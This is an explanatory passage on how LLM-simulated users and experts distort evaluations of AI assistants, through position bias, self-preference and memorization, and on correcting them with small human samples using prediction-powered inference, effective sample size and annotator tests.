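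An over-informed user can easily cause such errors, because it helps most when an assistant fails to ask for what it needs. In this invented example, assistant A asks good questions and assistant B answers at once:

| | Real users | Simulation adds 14 points to both | Simulated user states every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60% | 74% | 65% |
| Assistant B | 55% | 69% | 75% |

The 14-point error doesn't affect a choice between assistants A and B, but it matters to someone who will release an assistant only if it succeeds 70% of the time. It can also produce a wrong ranking if two developers test their assistants with different simulators. Seshadri and colleagues found that the same assistant's score rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer.

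*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that simulated users can rank systems. In the experiment, 530 people from 52 countries each talked to four versions of a Llama model, and GPT-4o then simulated each person. The versions' overall popularity with simulated and real users correlated at 0.98 when the simulated users held their own conversations, and at 0.99 when they judged transcripts of the real ones. However, judging transcripts swapped the top two versions, which were nearly tied among real users. Simulated users predicted individual preferences poorly, picking the person's favourite 32% of the time after their own conversations and 40% of the time from transcripts, compared with 25% by chance.

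After holding their own conversations, the simulated users chose the version listed first 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2% of the time. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so this bias affected every version about equally. If the order had been fixed, the bias could have changed which version came out on top.

Some errors affect only certain systems, and randomising the order cannot remove them. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how assistants respond to people's emotions, each of two simulators scored its own model higher than the other simulator did. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of emergency triage tools, the simulated patient could tell one tool that something was unknown but could not answer "not sure" to another. The paper acknowledges that this may have contributed to the difference between the tools.

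A simulated user that is too easily pleased can also hide a real difference between agents. In one replay by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, the user asked for a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files and another only wrote instructions for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

More lifelike simulated users do not necessarily produce a more accurate ranking of agents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used six simulators to rank nine agents and compared the results with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The most accurate simulated ranking put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. Another simulator, based on Claude Sonnet 5, reproduced real users' behaviour, goals and style better, but its ranking put only 26 pairs in the right order. With only nine agents, that difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason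 to assume that the most realistic simulator will correctly identify the best agent.

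## How can a small human sample check and correct simulated judgments?

A developer can find out how well a simulation works only by asking some real people the same questions. Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to use the human answers. In *heuristic validation*, researchers check that simulated and human answers look alike on some questions, then rely on the simulation alone for others. In *statistical calibration*, they keep the human answers in the final estimate and use them to measure and remove the simulation's error.

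### What each approach can support

Heuristic validation is often good enough for exploration. A hospital with twenty drafts of a consent form could have simulated patients read them all, then test the three most promising on real patients. The hospital might discard a good draft this way, but it would learn from the real patients if any of the three was bad.

A close match between simulated and human answers on some questions does not limit the error on the next, so it is not enough to support a claim about people, such as that pharmacists prefer one assistant to another. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

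Even small errors can distort results if they differ between groups. Hullman and colleagues describe a test by Naoki Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. A regression that treated those labels as human labels gave an estimate that was off by about 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Comparisons between experts and lay people are especially vulnerable, because errors in opposite directions for the two groups add up in the estimated difference between them.

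Calibration can support claims about people even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as the human answers come from a suitable sample and the model has not learned from them.

### The prediction-powered estimator

Imagine that a developer wants to know the average score pharmacists would give 10,000 chatbot replies. A simulated pharmacist scores all of them, and real pharmacists score 100 chosen at random. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two sets of scores:

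estimate = simulated mean on all replies + mean of (human − simulated) on the 100

If the simulated scores average 7.4 on all the replies and 7.6 on the 100 that the pharmacists also scored, and the pharmacists' scores average 6.5, the estimate is 7.4 + (6.5 − 7.6) = 6.3. The correction subtracts the 1.1 points by which the simulation overscored those 100 replies. The estimate is slightly below the pharmacists' average because the simulated scores suggest that the 100 replies were a little better than the rest.

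The estimate is unbiased however wrong the simulation is. Over many random samples, the simulated mean on the 100 replies equals the simulated mean on all of them, so the two cancel and leave the human mean. But a poor simulation adds noise. A later version therefore gives the simulation a weight, λ:

θ = Y_n − λ(F_n − F_N)

Here Y_n is the human mean on the n replies that people scored, F_n is the simulated mean on the same replies, and F_N is the simulated mean on all N. Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. When N is much larger than n, F_N hardly varies, so the variance of the estimate is

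Var(θ) = (σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_F + λ²σ_F²) / n

where σ_Y and σ_F are the standard deviations of the human and simulated scores, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is lowest when its derivative with respect to λ is zero, which happens at λ = ρσ_Y/σ_F. Substituting this value gives

Var(θ) = σ_Y²(1 − ρ²) / n

Without the simulation, the variance would be σ_Y²/n. With it, n human labels therefore give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone, a number called the *effective sample size*. The table shows the effective sample size for 100 human labels with the best weight and with a weight of 1, assuming that human and simulated scores have equal variance.

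| Correlation between human and simulated scores | Best weight | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 63 |
| 0.35 | 114 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 250 |

With a weight of 1 and a correlation below 0.5, the developer would do better to discard the simulation.

In practice, simulated answers have added only modestly to the precision of human samples. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which combining 100,000 simulated decisions with 10,000 human ones gave the same precision as at most 11,275 human decisions. In another study they cite, which used 100 human answers, simulation increased the effective sample size by at most 14%. Under the formula for estimating a mean, both gains correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human answers.

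For a single survey question, the correlation is measured across people, so it depends on how well the simulation predicts individual differences. Digital twins average a correlation of about 0.2. At that level, adding the simulation to 100 people's answers gives only about as much precision as surveying 104 people. A simulation that gives everyone the same answer adds no precision. Correlations across chatbot replies can be higher, because even a rough judge can tell an excellent reply from a terrible one.

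Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human answers to estimate the simulation's error would still need the simulation. That depends on what a human answer costs. If an expert label costs $20, a correlation of 0.5 between simulated and expert answers saves about $660 for every 100 labels, but a correlation of 0.2 saves only about $80.

### Why experts and lay people need separate corrections

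Lay people are much easier to recruit than experts, so a developer may be tempted to measure the simulation's error on lay people and apply the same correction to experts. The table uses the earlier example, in which the simulation reproduced almost none of the 30-point gap between how often experts and lay people prefer answer A.

| | Real | Simulated | Corrected using lay people | Corrected using each group |
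|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70% | 57% | 43% | 70% |
| Lay people | 40% | 54% | 40% | 40% |
| Gap | 30 points | 3 points | 3 points | 30 points |

The simulation is 14 points too high for lay people and 13 points too low for experts. Subtracting 14 points from both groups corrects the lay estimate but increases the expert error to 27 points, and the simulated gap between the groups stays at 3 points. A correction learned from equal numbers of both groups would be only half a point, because the two errors nearly cancel.

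The last column shows the average result of separate corrections. With 30 experts, the standard error would be about 8 points even if the simulation added no information, so the estimate would still usually be much more accurate than one corrected using lay people's judgments.

A correction borrowed from one group can help with another when the simulation makes similar errors for both. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* shows that if the two errors are equally large and have correlation c, using one to correct the other multiplies the number of people the simulation is worth by 1/(2(1 − c)). The correction therefore helps if c is above 0.5 and hurts if it is below.

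In US polls, the models' errors for a subgroup correlated with their errors for the whole public at 0.68 to 0.89. Claude Fable 5.2's subgroup predictions were as accurate as a sample of 27 real members of the group. Correcting them by the model's error for the whole public raised that number to 116, and putting the public's real answer in the prompt raised it to 163. But these were demographic and political groups. Errors about a profession's judgments may have less in common with errors about the public, and checking this would require answers from experts.

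### How many people is a simulation worth?

On 250 poll questions asked after the models' training, the same study found that sixteen models were each worth between 7 and 49 people. This number, r, also tells a researcher how to pool a simulation with n real answers:

pooled estimate = (n × human mean + r × simulated mean) / (n + r)

Across many questions, pooling n human answers with a simulation worth r people is as accurate on average as asking n + r people. Unlike prediction-powered inference, pooling learns the simulation's typical error from past questions, so it can work with very few new human answers. But it keeps part of the simulation's error on the current question. If a developer pools 10 experts with a simulation worth 30, three quarters of the estimate comes from the simulation, so a simulated answer that is 13 points too low makes the pooled estimate about 10 points too low.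 Such misses matter because half of the best model's squared error came from the tenth of questions where it did worst.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) addresses the false precision that comes from simulating too many answers. In its example, 40% of real people would say yes, but 60% of simulated answers are yes. The confidence interval from six simulated answers is wide enough to include 40%, but with eighteen or more it becomes too narrow to do so. The paper's method takes similar questions with known human answers and finds the largest number of simulated answers for which the confidence interval still contains the human average on nearly all of these questions.

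By this method, GPT-4o's simulated answers to US opinion questions were as informative as answers from about 58 people. For pupils' answers to mathematics questions, the equivalent was about 20 people or fewer for all eight models tested. The models are old, but the difference shows that a figure for public opinion may not hold for cardiologists.

A second model can't replace the human sample for checking simulated judgments. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, all sixteen models combined were worth 25 people on older surveys, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

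### The alternative annotator test

A developer who wants individual labels rather than an average needs to know whether a model can replace a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the others, counting ties for both.

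For each person, a statistical test then checks whether the model's success rate is higher than the person's minus a margin. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people. Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts, to allow for the cost of human work. A model can therefore beat an expert in this test even if its success rate is somewhat lower than the expert's.

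The test rewards a model for agreeing with the group rather than for disagreeing as real people do. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score.

The original test also needs many labels from each person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, too few to compare the model reliably with any one of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by drawing three human labels for each item and replacing one with the model's. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10%. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in 47% of 201 combinations of model and dataset when the best prompt was used for each.

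Omar and colleagues also offer two variants better suited to simulated groups. The first runs the test separately within each group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all annotators, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The second also fails a model that makes the labels agree too much, so it can detect heterogeneity collapse. A developer simulating experts and lay people could use the two together.

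Trying many prompts makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), at least one combination of model and prompt passed the original test on 90 of 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of all combinations passed. A developer who picks a combination this way should test it again on new items.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* proposes the weaker rule of keeping a judge if its agreement with experts is not distinguishable from the experts' agreement with one another. With few experts, even a poor judge could pass, because a small sample often fails to detect a real difference. The annotator tests are safer because they pass a model only if the data show it is not much worse than a person.

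### A step-by-step check by expertise group

Combining these methods gives a practical test for a developer who wants to simulate experts and lay people:

1. Draw items at random from those the simulation will have to judge, preferably ones written after the model's training. Ask real experts and real lay people to judge the same items with the same instructions.
2. Find the human ceiling by reserving a random half of each human group, and repeat this with many random splits.
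3. Have the model judge the items as an expert, as a lay person and with no persona, several times each. Choose the prompts on separate items.
4. Compare each persona's average and spread with those of the real group, the human ceiling and the no-persona answers. If the expert persona is no closer to the experts than the no-persona answers are, it has added nothing useful.
5. Calculate gap recovery and its interval by repeatedly resampling both the people and the items.
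6. Correct each group's average using that group's own answers.
7. Repeat the simulated part after any change of model or prompt.

Suppose the real gap is 12 points with a standard error of 3, and the simulated gap is 5 points, so gap recovery is 5/12, or 0.42. Allowing only for uncertainty in the real gap, the 95% interval for gap recovery runs from about 0.28 to 0.82. The simulation clearly understates the gap, but the developer cannot tell whether it does so by about a fifth or by nearly three quarters.

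Comparing the two halves of the human sample is useful. With this standard error, one half could easily show a gap of 9 points and the other 15, a ratio of 0.6. A single split could therefore make one half look like a poor simulation of the other, even though both consist of real people.

Repeating the test takes little extra work because the developer can reuse the human answers. They should be kept private, though, so that they do not end up in the next model's training data.

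It also helps to spread the human answers across all the questions. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, asking 50 people every question and pooling their answers with Claude Fable 5.2's was worth as much as asking 81 people each question. Asking 100 people half the questions and using their answers to help the model predict the rest was worth as much as asking 72.

### Where a small sample falls short

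Asking the same few experts more questions cannot make up for having so few of them. Suppose some experts are consistently stricter than others, and their average ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. With four experts, the standard error of the mean is 5 points even after thousands of items. If the measured gap between simulated and expert ratings is 12 points, the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 22. The range should be even wider because four people give a poor estimate of how much experts vary. Resampling only the items would hide this uncertainty. Giarimpampa and colleagues, whose sample had six security professionals, recommend using simulated experts to pilot surveys and generate hypotheses, but not to replace real experts.

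Strong disagreement among experts makes it unclear what the simulation should match. Omar and colleagues advise using their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can start to pass when agreement falls below 0.1. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health replies sometimes agreed even less than that, measured on a similar scale. The developer could then estimate the share of experts who hold each view instead of correcting an average, but that requires more experts.

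A simulation can look far better than it is if the model was trained on the published survey answers. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on 21 questions from the General Social Survey but between 13 and 79 on six other survey programmes, which suggests that it had memorized some of the answers. Memorization can also spoil a correction. If the model has already seen the human scores for the 100 replies, its error on them will be close to zero, so the developer will subtract almost nothing and leave the errors on the other 9,900 in place.

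A correction is also reliable only for items like those in the sample. If the pharmacists scored replies about common painkillers, researchers can't use those scores to estimate how wrong the simulation is about chemotherapy. They can give more weight to the sampled items that most resemble the new ones, but this fails if the sample contains nothing similar. The same problem arises when training leads an AI to use kinds of arguments that its simulated judge has never evaluated.

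Even with a perfect sample, prediction-powered inference corrects only the average, not the individual labels. This is enough to compare two assistants' average scores, but a reward model learns from the label on each pair of replies. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that uses the human answers to predict the simulation's error on each item, then subtracts the predicted error. This requires enough human answers to show where the errors occur. With a small sample, the method may fit chance differences instead of a real pattern.
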